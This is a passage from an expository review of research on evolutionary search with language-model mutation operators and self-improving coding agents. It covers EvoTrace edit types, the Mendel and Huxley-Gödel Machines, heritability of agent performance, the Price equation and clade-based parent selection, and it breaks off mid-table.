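*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines this variation in EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 complete search runs. The runs used four frameworks: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX, which adapts its search strategy during a run. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Five language models wrote the edits: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two DeepSeek models. Each run lasted 100 iterations,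 and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs, which the dataset stores with their parents, prompts and scores.

The researchers read samples of the edits and grouped them until no new categories emerged. A language model then labelled every edit:

| Type of edit | What it does | Example from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or settings | A slightly different cooling rate in a search for well-spaced points |
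| Local refinement | Adjusts part of an existing routine | A bonus for positions near the boundary |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach | A formula in place of a search through many graph sizes |
| Composition | Adds a component beside the existing ones | A new way of swapping steps in a plan |
| Efficiency | Gets the same result with less computation | A partial sort in place of a full one |
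| Bug fix | Corrects a fault | A check on whether a helper function failed |
| Pruning | Removes a component | Deletion of a final round of random shaking |
| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing what it does | A definition moved above the code that uses it |
| External dependency | Adds or removes a library | Two libraries for gradient-based optimisation |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common label, but other kinds of edit were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the odds of improvement for edits with and without each label. The odds ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural change. For example, if 20% of edits without the label raised the score, a ratio of 3.58 would mean that 47% of edits with it did, and a ratio of 1.55 would mean 28%.

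The figure for external dependencies is the least reliable. It comes from only 104 edits, and when a researcher checked 200 edits by hand, this was the only label that the language model had not applied reliably. About two-thirds of all edits had more than one label, so the ratio for a new library includes the effects of other changes. In the table's example, the parent was apparently just a placeholder comment with an instruction to paste in a program. The child had over 100 lines of code and would probably have scored higher even without the new libraries. The figures for efficiency and architectural change come from more edits (464 and 1,075), but those edits often had other labels too.

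Tuning was also useful. It was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general, and 1.27 times as common in the lineages of the final programs. Tuning edits are easy to write and seldom break anything, so a search can accumulate many small gains from them, although Pelleriti and colleagues also found that an ordinary tuning program could often match those gains. Architectural changes were rarer, but each was more likely to succeed. The prompt could request more of them, though their success rate might fall once the model had produced its most promising ones.

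### Deleted lines that return

In one run, a program for placing points had a cooling rate of 0.99992. A child changed it to 0.99988, and a few iterations later a descendant restored 0.99992. The search then removed and restored 0.99992 a second time. A random draw from a continuous range would almost never produce the same number twice, but a language model tends to produce certain values repeatedly, and its prompt usually doesn't show that an ancestor tried them.

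Pelleriti and colleagues report that in the median run, about 30% of added lines matched lines that the same lineage had already deleted. These lines typically returned five iterations after they were deleted. The share of such lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, as one might expect when the number of deleted lines keeps growing.

The main text describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing, so the share of exact restorations is probably lower. Some matches could also be harmless, since a short line such as `return score` can reappear in quite different code. Others could be repairs that restore lines that should not have been deleted.

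Even so, some edits repeat ideas that the search has already tried. The format in which a model submits its edits affects the kind of repetition. On one contest problem, repeats that differed from earlier lines only in their numbers made up 20% of the changed lines when a DeepSeek model sent a list of edits, but 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what its lineage has deleted, or filtering out edits that bring it back, but they tested neither remedy.

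### Replaying a breakthrough

A language model may write an unusually good child by luck, or because the prompt made a good child likely. To find out which, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 cases where a program had set a new best score in its run. They gave a language model each original prompt ten more times and scored the results.

Replaying the prompts almost always produced a program that ran, but almost never the original program. The median replay still recovered 76% of the original score. Each prompt contained the parent program, its score and often other programs, and this context seems to have made a good score repeatable without determining the exact program. If an archive had lost the winning program but kept its prompt, replaying the prompt could often have produced a reasonable substitute.

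The 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement over the parent. If a parent scores 80 and its record-breaking child scores 100, a replay that scores 76 has lost the entire gain. In one example, an autocorrelation inequality, the replays reached 96% of the original score, but Pelleriti and colleagues classify them as reverting to the parent. In another, circle packing, they matched the breakthrough almost exactly. Replays should also score somewhat lower on average because the researchers picked the originals for being the best so far. The experiment clearly shows that different programs can do similar work, but it is weaker evidence that the gains are repeatable. Comparing each replay's score with the parent's would settle whether they are.

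The winning programs were also only a few steps removed from the starting ones, with a median lineage of four steps on the contest problems and six on the mathematical ones. Most programs in a run contributed nothing to the winner's code, though some may have appeared in prompts.

Lineages are short partly because the runs are short. The best program typically appeared around iteration 49 on the contest problems and iteration 75 on the mathematical ones. If a controller drew every parent at random from all earlier programs, the 49th new program would be about 4.5 steps from the start on average, and the 75th about 4.9, which is about as long as the observed lineages. Small changes can't accumulate much in so few steps, so each edit has to improve the program considerably. AlphaEvolve's matrix program, with 15 successive mutations, came from a much larger search.

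### Which models make good mutation operators

A model that solves problems well is not necessarily good at improving solutions. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models in the same evolutionary search. Most of the models dated from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several Mistral and Llama models, so the study's ranking is out of date.

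The eight tasks covered route planning, prompt writing, finding equations that fit data and writing rules for packing items into bins. For each task, every model ran twice for 30 generations from the same starting population. The controller drew parents from the best fifth of the population. The model received up to three of them with their scores and wrote a better child. The study produced about 72,000 candidate solutions.

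The researchers compared the final results with several measures:

- **Zero-shot performance** is the best score among 12 attempts without any parents to work from.
- **Breakthrough rate** is the share of generations that improve on the best score so far.
- **Local refinement rate** is the share of valid children that beat the parents in their prompt.
- **Parent-child distance** is how much a child differs from those parents. For routes, it is the share of connections between cities that changed.
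- **Novelty** is the distance from a solution to the most similar earlier one.

Zero-shot performance explained about 10% of the variation in final results, breakthrough rate about 20%, and the two together about 25%. Novelty explained almost none. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model had an average zero-shot score of 42.8, below GPT-4o's 53.3, but it finished with the highest average, 81.6, compared with 77.4 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first generation but finished at 75.3.

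The link between breakthroughs and final results is partly built in, because when runs start from the same population, one can finish ahead only by improving more. The local refinement rate is more informative because it measures how often a mutation improved on the parents the model had read. It was the strongest predictor in a comparison that included zero-shot performance and parent-child distance. Larger changes were associated with worse results, but this association disappeared once the analysis controlled for the refinement rate. Large changes therefore seem to have done harm mainly because they were less likely to improve on the parents.

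This fits with the success of architectural changes in EvoTrace. A large edit can be worth making if the model is good enough to make it work, and the models in EvoTrace were considerably newer. In the older models' runs, novelty was still associated with more breakthroughs when the population had gathered around similar solutions, but not when the solutions were scattered.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the role of refinement by having a second model, with similar zero-shot performance but a lower refinement rate, make some of the mutations. As the second model's share grew, results on a 60-city route and on bin packing got steadily worse. The effect was weaker and less consistent for prompts that summarise dialogue. This is better evidence for the role of refinement than a correlation, although the two models could have differed in other ways. AlphaEvolve's users sometimes got better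 results by adding a weaker model, so a weak refiner may still be useful when its ideas are different enough.

A short trial of how often a model's children outperform their parents would be a better guide to choosing a mutation operator than the model's own scores on the task. The best operator could also change during a run, since breakthroughs became rarer in later generations.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine

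The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each change on the record of one failed task. That record may reflect a real weakness in the agent or an accident of the task. By then, however, the archive holds many other records that could help to tell the two apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, use these records in two new mutation operators alongside the old one:

- **Clonal mutation** shows the agent one of its own failures, as in earlier systems.
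- **Reaction-norm mutation** shows the agent its records on two tasks, at least one of them a failure, and asks what they have in common or how they differ. In biology, a reaction norm describes how the same genes produce different traits in different environments.
- **Cross-lineage hybridisation** compares two agents from different lineages on the same task. If one solved it, the other tries to work out what the successful agent did and adapt the idea to its own code. If both failed, the agent with the better record is edited, using the other's attempt for comparison.

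Hybridisation compares two agents that have tried the same task. It does not splice their code, so a useful idea can spread between agents whose files would not work together. The controller gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed, to make it more common for two agents to have tried the same one. It then picks at random, with adjustable odds, among the operators for which it has enough records.

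Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent has many features, each either sound or faulty, and it fails a task if any feature that the task needs is faulty. The chance that an edit repairs a fault is

p = s × f / n,

where n is the number of features under suspicion, f is the number of those that are faulty, and s is the chance of a successful repair once the editor has picked a faulty feature.

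Suppose a task needs searching, editing, testing and file handling, and only testing is faulty. After the agent fails this task, any of the four features could be at fault, so the editor has a one in four chance of picking the right one. The agent then fails a second task, which needs testing, file handling and two features that the first task didn't. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in testing or file handling, and the editor's chance rises to one half.

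The argument assumes that the failures share a cause. If editing caused one failure and something else caused the other, the features common to both could all be sound, and the comparison would mislead the editor. In simulations, the new operators helped only when comparisons made repairs more likely. Only experiments with real agents can show whether comparisons have that effect in practice.

Liu and colleagues compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents in the same way but has only clonal mutation. Both used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same starting agent, 200 task evaluations and 24 new agents. The evolved Polyglot agents then attempted tasks from two other benchmarks without further changes:

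| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolution on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolution on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The lead is about nine tasks on Polyglot but only three on SWE-bench Verified. The gains on the other two benchmarks suggest that the agents had learned more than how to pass the Polyglot tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

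In their ablation, removing reaction-norm mutation lowered the Polyglot score from 93.2% to 79.7%, and removing hybridisation lowered it to 74.6%. The version without hybridisation still had reaction-norm mutation, which the Huxley-Gödel Machine lacks, yet it scored about three points lower than that system. Either reaction-norm mutation works well only with hybridisation, or scores can vary by several points from run to run. The full system's 15-point lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is large enough to suggest a real benefit, but each operator's contribution is uncertain.

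### Population-Centered Evolution

Hybridisation compares two agents at a time, whereas Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, compare every agent that has tried a task. They noticed that the agents in a population together often solve far more tasks than the best agent solves alone. In one run of an earlier system, Group-Evolving Agents, the difference was nine tasks out of 60. That system picks two parents and lets each learn from the other's records, but it leaves the rest of the population out of the diagnosis.

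Population-Centered Evolution adds a step before the diagnosis. After the controller chooses a parent and a task, a program tallies the outcomes of all the agents' attempts at that task. A language model then reads a selection of the logs, code and earlier changes. It writes an observation of at most 60 words about why the results differ and names up to three files to inspect. The tallies, the observation and the file names form the "population block". The diagnosing model checks the block against the parent's code and proposes one change.

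For example, agents in the population had made 17 attempts at a Django bug. Six solved it, ten submitted an empty patch and one changed only test files. Earlier agents had allowed more retries after an empty patch, but this had not reliably helped. The diagnosing model found that an agent could finish without checking whether it had changed anything, so the child received such a check and a limited number of attempts at repair. Given only one parent's record of this bug, the diagnosing model had instead proposed extra instructions about checking the code.

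Yan and colleagues compared their method with Group-Evolving Agents, using the same DeepSeek models, starting agent and schedule of ten generations with two children each. In the main runs, their method had a success rate of 72.1% on 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 68.9% for Group-Evolving Agents, and 96.7% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, compared with 90.8%. On tasks not used in the search, it solved 102 of 140 on SWE-bench, compared with 98, and 160 of 165 on Polyglot, compared with 149. The SWE-bench difference could be due to chance. But every run of their method found an agent with a higher search score than any run of Group-Evolving Agents on the same benchmark, across two runs of each method on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot.

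The improvement came from combining abilities in one agent, since the populations as a whole solved about as many tasks as before. The average gap between the share of tasks solved by the whole population and the share solved by its best agent shrank from 14.4 to 0.6 percentage points on Polyglot, and from 14.2 to 10.0 on SWE-bench.

The block's effect on the typical child varied between runs. In the main Polyglot run, the median child solved 48.5 of the 60 search tasks, compared with 47.5 under the old method, while the best child solved all 60, compared with 54. In the other two runs, the median rose by 13 and 15 tasks. The largest improvement of a child over its parent in each run was between 17 and 19 tasks, compared with 6 to 8 under the old method.

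Further Polyglot runs tested which information mattered:

| Information added to the diagnosis | Best search score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None (Group-Evolving Agents) | 54 |
| An analysis of the parents' records only | 55 |
| A separate summary of every agent's record | 56 |
| Counts of outcomes across the population | 59 |
| The observation only | 59 |
| Counts and observation | 60 |
| The full block | 60 |

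Summaries of every agent helped much less than a comparison of them. Bare counts did surprisingly well, although they do show whether a failure is common and what form it takes. With counts alone, the median child solved only 42 tasks, so that run's result came from a few very good children. Each row shows a single run, and differences of one task mean little.

Yan and colleagues also tested how the block affects mutations. They took three diagnoses from a finished SWE-bench run and, for each, asked for five proposals with the block and five without it, keeping the parent, its code and its task record fixed. In one case, the number of proposals to change how the agent runs a task, instead of just its instructions, rose from two to five with the block. In another, it rose from none to two, and giving the model other agents' raw failure logs did not have this effect. In the third case, the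 block did not increase the number of such proposals.

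## How far offspring inherit their parents' performance

A child agent can keep nearly all of its parent's code and still perform worse, as many broken children in the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

### Copied code and inherited performance

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes an extreme example, in which tiny language models reproduce by writing out a 1,791-byte Python program from memory. A surrounding system runs the program, which trains a new model to write out the same text. Any errors in the text are mutations.

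Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each parent. The three generations had 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The other 17 offspring had wrong characters in their programs, and none of them could reproduce. One inherited almost the whole program but saved its trained model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the surrounding system couldn't find the model.

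Hintze then added comments to the program. The models copy these comments, but the computer ignores them. One model wrote "evs." instead of "ever" in a comment and still worked. All 20 of its offspring carried the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. The models thus reliably passed on harmless changes, but changes to the working code were fatal.

The first experiment can't be used to estimate heritability, even though 43 of its 60 offspring were exact copies. All three parents had the same program, so there were no differences between them for the offspring to inherit.

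### The slope of offspring on parents

Biologists often estimate heritability by plotting each offspring's trait against the average of its parents' and fitting a straight line. If the slope is 1, parents that are 10 points above average have offspring that are also 10 points above average. If it is 0.5, their offspring are 5 points above average, and if it is 0, the parents' scores don't help predict their offspring's.

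*Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to simulated robots made of a core, rigid bricks and moving joints. The program scored robots on their speed over 30 seconds on flat ground. It evolved populations of 100 robots for 50 generations, and each robot had two parents.

The researchers compared two ways of encoding a robot. The first was a tree that listed the robot's parts and how they connected. The second was a set of rules, known as an L-system, that expanded into building instructions, so one changed rule could alter many parts of the body. These are the slopes from the first generation of parents to their offspring:

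| Trait | Tree | L-system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Balance | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Proportions | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Number of limbs | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The slope predicts how much a population will gain from selection:

expected gain = slope × selection differential,

where the selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average. If they are 10 units faster than average, the tree encoding should produce offspring that are 7.4 units faster, and the L-system only 3.5. The early results fitted this prediction. The L-system populations started with more variety and some faster robots, but the tree populations improved more quickly over the first ten generations.

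Later estimates were less reliable. As the L-system robots became more alike, their points on the graph clustered together, and the fitted slope varied widely between generations. In the last generation, the slope for balance was almost 1, but De Carlo and colleagues attribute this to many overlapping points rather than to strong inheritance. Heritability is therefore best measured early in a search, before selection has removed most of the differences between parents.

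No study appears to have published a slope of offspring scores on parent scores for agents built on language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and the EvoTrace dataset both include the parents and scores needed to calculate one. But a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench produced only about 41 working children. A slope based on 41 pairs would have a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, which would make it hard to tell moderate heritability from none.

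### Noise in the parents' scores

Test scores also contain luck, which makes heritability look lower than it is. Some parents score well because they were lucky, and their offspring can inherit ability but not luck, so the offspring of high-scoring parents tend to score closer to the average.

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The standard deviation of its score, a measure of how much the score would vary between tests, is

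√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063,

or about 6 points. If the agents' true scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured slope will be

true slope × 5² / (5² + 6.3²) = true slope × 0.38.

Even if every child inherited its parent's ability perfectly, the slope would be only about 0.38. Noise in the children's scores scatters the points on the graph but doesn't flatten the line. More tasks per agent would help:

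| Tasks per agent | Standard deviation from luck | Slope with perfect inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 points | 0.17 |
| 60 | 6.3 points | 0.38 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 0.68 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.84 |

But accurate scores are expensive. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost per task on SWE-bench, testing one agent on 500 tasks would cost about $2,900.

Luck can also make a harmless mutation look damaging. In a population with an average of 40%, an agent that scores 50% on 60 tasks probably has a true score of about 44%. If its children also score 44%, they are no worse than their parent, although they appear to be six points worse.

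The calculation assumes that every task is equally uncertain, so it may exaggerate the problem when all agents attempt the same tasks. An agent might always solve 15 of the 60 tasks, never solve 27, and solve each of the other 18 half the time. It would still average 40%, but its score would vary by only 3.5 points, and the slope with perfect inheritance would be 0.67. Researchers can measure the noise by testing each parent twice. If they didn't pick the parents for their scores, they can correct the slope by dividing it by the correlation between the two sets of results.

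Scores for AlphaEvolve's circle packings don't have this noise, because the sum of a packing's radii is the same every time it is measured. However, a program that searches at random may find a different packing the next time it runs.

### The Price equation

A search's average score can rise because better parents have more offspring, or because offspring tend to improve on their parents. In 1970, George Price published an equation that separates the two:

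change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a parent's score, w is its number of offspring and w̄ is the average number of offspring per parent. Δz is the average score of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own score. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when higher-scoring parents tend to have more offspring, and E is the average over all parents.

*Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) labels the first term selection and the second transmission. It leaves out the division by w̄, which makes no difference when parents have one offspring each on average, as in this example:

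| Parent's score | Number of offspring | Offspring's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | None |
| 40 | 1 | 45 |
| 50 | 2 | 44 and 39 |

The parents average 36.7 and the offspring 42.7, a rise of 6 points. Counting each parent once for every offspring it has gives scores of 40, 50 and 50, which average 46.7. The selection term is the difference between this and the parents' ordinary average, 10 points. The three offspring differ from their parents by +5, −6 and −11, and the average of these differences, −4, is the transmission term.

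If an archive keeps the parents, they count as unchanged copies of themselves, and the new population has six members with an average of 39.7. The selection term falls to 5 and the transmission term to −2, so the mean rises by only 3 points. The archive's average therefore understates how quickly new variants are improving.

The equation is true by definition, so we can't use it to tell what would have happened with different parents. In the example, the parent that scored 20 had no offspring. If its offspring would also have scored about 43, choosing better parents made no difference and heritability may have been zero. The selection term would still be 10, because it depends only on the parents' scores and numbers of offspring. But the slope may instead have been 0.6, with edits having no general tendency to help or harm. In that case, the selection differential of 10 would produce the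 same gain of 6.

Random mutations tend to make the transmission term negative, but a language model's edits can make it positive. If each of the three parents had one child that scored 5 points higher than its parent, the selection term would be zero, but the mean would still rise by 5 points. A rising mean is therefore not enough to show that selection is working.

### A population without selection

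Choosing parents at random is one way to measure the effect of mutation alone. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included this control in an experiment with populations of 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. For 25 rounds, the agents answered arithmetic questions, such as finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers.

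In one version, agents earned money for answering and paid a fine for each wrong answer. The program replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of agents chosen from the five most profitable. The neutral version had no money, and each round the program removed two random agents and copied random survivors. In both versions, Claude wrote the new prompts with instructions to rewrite the old prompt "with variation", but without seeing scores or examples of failure.

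Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% with selection and from 38% to 67% without it. If both increases are real, rewriting alone could account for about half of the improvement. But the increase without selection comes from ten runs and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117). The difference in final accuracy between the two versions was significant, which is evidence that selection contributed to the improvement.

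Subtracting the neutral version's rise from the rise in the version with fines might understate the effect of selection. The neutral version replaced about two agents per round, compared with 0.74 in the version with fines, so its prompts were rewritten more often. If each rewrite tended to help, the neutral population had more chances to improve.

### AgentGA and its children from scratch

Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AGENTGA*, compared candidates that had a parent with candidates that had none. Their system, AgentGA, uses an agent to write prediction programs for 16 competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website. The agent doesn't evolve. Instead, a candidate with a parent inherits a folder containing the parent's code, notes and earlier attempts with their scores.

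Each search has three slots, and each slot holds the best solution produced there so far, called its elite. In every round, the system launches a new agent for each slot. The agent usually gets the elite's folder but sometimes starts from scratch. Its solution replaces the elite only if it scores higher.

From the second round onwards, 6.4% of the 714 inheriting children scored below the elite, compared with 82.2% of the 45 children started from scratch.

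This comparison strongly favours inheritance because an inheriting child first reruns its parent's best solution, then makes about three new attempts, and is scored on the best of them all. If every new attempt fails, the child can still tie with its parent, as 22.4% of inheriting children did. Single attempts had much more mixed results. Of 2,156 new attempts by inheriting children, 53.0% beat the parent and 44.2% did worse.

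A child that started from scratch also had only about four attempts to beat a solution that earlier agents might have refined for many rounds. Such children won 37.5% of their contests in rounds 2 to 5 but none in rounds 16 to 20. Tan and colleagues also measured both groups against a fixed target, the best score from the first round. Inheriting children beat it 87.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for those that started from scratch. This comparison avoids the rising target, but the inheriting children still had better starting material and the benefit of the rerun.

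For a fairer test, Tan and colleagues ran a separate control in which every agent started from scratch. It kept the three slots and the same model but passed nothing between agents. They then submitted the best solutions to Kaggle and recorded the share of human teams that each one outranked:

| Version | Average share of teams outranked | Scored experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One long-running agent | 61.2% | 694 |
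| From scratch, stopping after three rounds without improvement | 65.8% | 1,271 |
| From scratch, all 20 rounds | 67.3% | 4,007 |
| AgentGA, with the same stopping rule | 71.1% | 3,286 |

AgentGA led the control by 5.4 points under the same stopping rule and by 3.9 points when the control ran for all 20 rounds. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero. Inheritance probably helped, but much less than one would expect from the contrast between 6.4% and 82.2%. The control also lacked the instructions that AgentGA gives only to inheriting agents, such as to combine two solutions or remove one component at a time, and these could account for part of the difference.

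During the search, the best score improved in 75% of AgentGA's rounds and 15.5% of the control's. But better search scores didn't always lead to better rankings. In one competition, a lineage improved its search score by 10% while the share of teams it outranked fell from 31.5% to 26.0%. The search had tested solutions on randomly chosen past data, whereas Kaggle tested them on a later period.

None of these comparisons measures heritability, which would require comparing the children of better parents with the children of worse ones. Heritability would be zero if children reached the same score from any working folder, even if they still did better than children that started from scratch. The long run of improvements in AgentGA suggests that better parents had better children, but the rule that each child first reruns its parent's solution would produce much of that pattern by itself.

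### "Lineage Is Memory"

In GEPA and similar systems, the language model usually edits a surviving parent and reads about its failures. A good result could therefore come from the inherited text or from the feedback. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) varied the two separately in searches for prompts and short Python functions.

The language model edited the original version in every round in half of the conditions, and the best version found so far in the other half. The researchers combined both approaches with several kinds of feedback, including the first four failures, four varied failures, four random results and a summary of every failure. Each search could evaluate at most 8 prompts or 12 programs, and each condition had ten runs per task. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the edits in the main experiment.

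Editing the best version so far instead of the original raised held-out accuracy by an average of 23.8 percentage points across four kinds of feedback and seven tasks. The table shows the results when the model saw the first four failures, except for the "no feedback" column, which comes from searches that edited the original without seeing any results. The last column gives the share of the parent's solved search examples that its child also solved, when the parent was the best version so far.

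| Task | No feedback | Editing the original | Editing the best so far | Solved examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming types of data | 27.9% | 40.8% | 91.7% | 70% |
| Rewriting dates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Routing support requests | 0% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 91% |
| Replying under company policies | 5.6% | 29.4% | 98.1% | 83% |
| Drawing inferences from negated sentences | 89.7% | 89.9% | 91.0% | 97% |
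| Reading durations (Python) | 63.3% | 56.2% | 96.3% | 95% |
| Reading file sizes (Python) | 73.8% | 76.7% | 92.9% | 83% |

Neither much better feedback nor a larger model replaced inheritance. Editing the best version using four failures as feedback scored 15.7 points higher than editing the original using a summary of every failure and the expected answers. On three prompt tasks, using the larger GPT-4.1 to write the edits gave no clear improvement over GPT-4.1-mini, while editing the best version still added 38 points.

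The effect of editing the best version comes from more than the inherited text. Once a version solves an example, another failure replaces it on the list of failures. On the five tasks where the model didn't already do well, this list covered 46% to 86% of the examples over a run when searches edited the best version, but only the same four examples when they edited the original. Editing the best version also allowed the model to solve a problem in several small steps.

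When both kinds of search received the full summary with expected answers, the benefit of editing the best version fell to 13.9 points. This is a better estimate of the value of inherited text, although the summaries still left out detail and the searches differed in how many steps they could take.

Yang and Shi also acknowledge that most of their tasks suited inheritance. They had left important rules out of the original prompts, so the search had to collect those rules from feedback. On two public benchmarks, the benefit averaged 8.8 points. It was 15.8 points on Banking77, where the model classified bank customers' questions, but only 1.7 on a test of translation errors.

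A child prompt can inherit facts its parent learned, as an experiment on Banking77 shows. The researchers used 12 categories and hid their names from the original prompt, so the model could learn a name only from an example it got wrong. Searches that edited the best version reached 37.2% accuracy, and their final prompts contained an average of 5.6 category names. When a follow-up experiment added one sentence telling the model to copy such facts into the prompt, accuracy rose to 85.6% and the average rose to 11.7 names. Searches that used the same sentence but always edited the original prompt kept only the four names they saw in each round and scored 31.7%.

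Inheritance helps a child only if the parent has learned something the child would otherwise lack. In the translation test, the original prompt already listed all six possible answers, and adding a sentence of copied facts lowered accuracy by 6.1 points.

Like AgentGA, this experiment compares having a lineage with having none. The parent was always the best version, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second-best version would have produced worse offspring.

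### Resemblance from the shared model

The share of a parent's solved examples that its child also solves is an unreliable measure of inheritance, because the frozen model may be able to solve those examples anyway. On the date task, children solved every example their parents had solved. But the model could also solve the whole held-out test after rewriting the original prompt with no feedback, so a child would have performed just as well without inheriting anything from an improved parent.

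In the routing task, the model scored zero without feedback because it couldn't guess the names of the support queues. Children still solved 91% of the examples their parents had solved. The feedback listed only the parent's remaining failures, so most of this ability must have come from the parent's prompt.

Coding agents with the same frozen model tend to have similar scores, whether or not they are related. Suppose the model can solve 24 of 60 bugs with any working scaffold, and good scaffolds let it solve up to 6 more. A parent might solve 28 bugs and its child 27, but two unrelated agents would also score about the same. The slope avoids this problem because it doesn't change when 24 is added to every score. A positive slope means that better parents tend to have better-scoring children.

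Researchers who combine data from different searches can still overestimate inheritance, because a parent and its child run on the same model. For example, agents on a weak model might all score about 20%, while agents on a stronger one score about 60%. Even if a parent's score didn't predict its child's within either search, the slope across the combined data would be close to 1, because low-scoring parents would have low-scoring children and high-scoring parents would have high-scoring ones. Biologists face the same problem when related plants grow in the same soil. Researchers should therefore estimate the slope separately for each model and set of tasks.

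The model can also link two traits in every agent. In the arithmetic experiment, agents that wrote longer answers were usually more accurate. The correlation was 0.82 in the version with fines and 0.78 in the neutral version, where nothing selected for either trait. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute the link to the model. Traits that evolve together weren't necessarily brought together by selection.

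Researchers could estimate heritability for coding agents by taking parents from an early archive, regardless of score, and forking each one several times. They could test the parents twice on tasks the search hadn't used, then plot the children's scores on the same tasks against the parents' scores. This would show whether better parents have better children, but not whether they also have better descendants several generations later.

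## Choosing which variant to copy next

A search copies a variant to produce better descendants, but the variant's score only measures what it can do now. One coding agent may score well because it makes three attempts at every bug, which leaves its descendants little to add. Another may score lower but keep a clear record of its mistakes, which helps all its descendants. Population-based training had this problem when it copied networks that had improved early and were about to stop improving.

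Most systems still choose parents mainly by their current scores. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes SICA, which always has the best agent in its archive write the next one. Half of an agent's rating comes from its benchmark score, and a quarter each from its speed and cost. The Darwin Gödel Machine can also choose weaker agents as parents, but its selection formula doesn't include how well an agent's children perform.

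### Clade metaproductivity

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, judge an agent by its clade. They call the quantity they want to know *clade metaproductivity*, or CMP. Suppose the controller copies agent a next and then continues the search until the budget runs out. CMP is the performance one should expect from the best agent in a's clade at that point:

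CMP(a) = E[U(best agent in a's final clade)],

where U is the true share of tasks that an agent solves, E is the average over all the ways the search could go, and "best" means best by the system's own final ranking.

The value of copying a variant depends on how much of the budget remains. If the controller can make only one more copy, only the quality of that child matters. If it can make a thousand, an agent that is mediocre at the task but good at writing other agents may be a better choice than the current leader.

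Nobody can calculate CMP during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from results it already has:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by a and its descendants / tasks attempted by a and its descendants.

This estimate is an average of past results, whereas CMP concerns the best future agent. The system narrows the gap by testing its better agents more often, which gives their results more weight in the average. For example, suppose a clade has one agent that solves 70% of tasks and nine that each solve 30%. If every agent has attempted 20 tasks, the estimate is 34%. If the best agent has attempted 100 tasks and the others 10 each, the estimate is 51%.

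### Making a new agent or testing an old one

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent as soon as it has made it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates the two jobs and gives out one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. At each step it does the following:

1. The controller counts the tests so far, N, where a test is one agent's attempt at one task. If the archive holds no more than N^0.6 agents, it makes a new agent. Otherwise it runs another test. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.
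2. To choose a parent, the controller draws a random number for every agent and copies the agent with the highest number. Each number comes from a beta distribution with parameters τ(1 + S) and τ(1 + F), where S and F are the successes and failures of the agent's whole clade.
3. To choose an agent to test, it makes the same kind of draw using each agent's own successes and failures.

This method is called Thompson sampling. The draws centre roughly on the pass rate and vary less as results accumulate, so an agent with few results sometimes gets a high draw and is chosen. The multiplier τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and reaches 10 when a tenth of the budget is left, which makes the draws much less random and concentrates the search on the agents with the highest pass rates.

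When the search ends, the system returns the agent whose success rate has the highest first percentile, which is the rate the agent has a 99% chance of exceeding, given its results. An agent that has solved three out of three tasks therefore ranks below one that has solved 36 out of 60.

Here is an invented example early in a search, when τ is about 1:

| Agent | Own results | Its two children | Whole clade |
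|---|---|---|---|
| G | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 of 20 and 12 of 20 | 31 of 60 (52%) |
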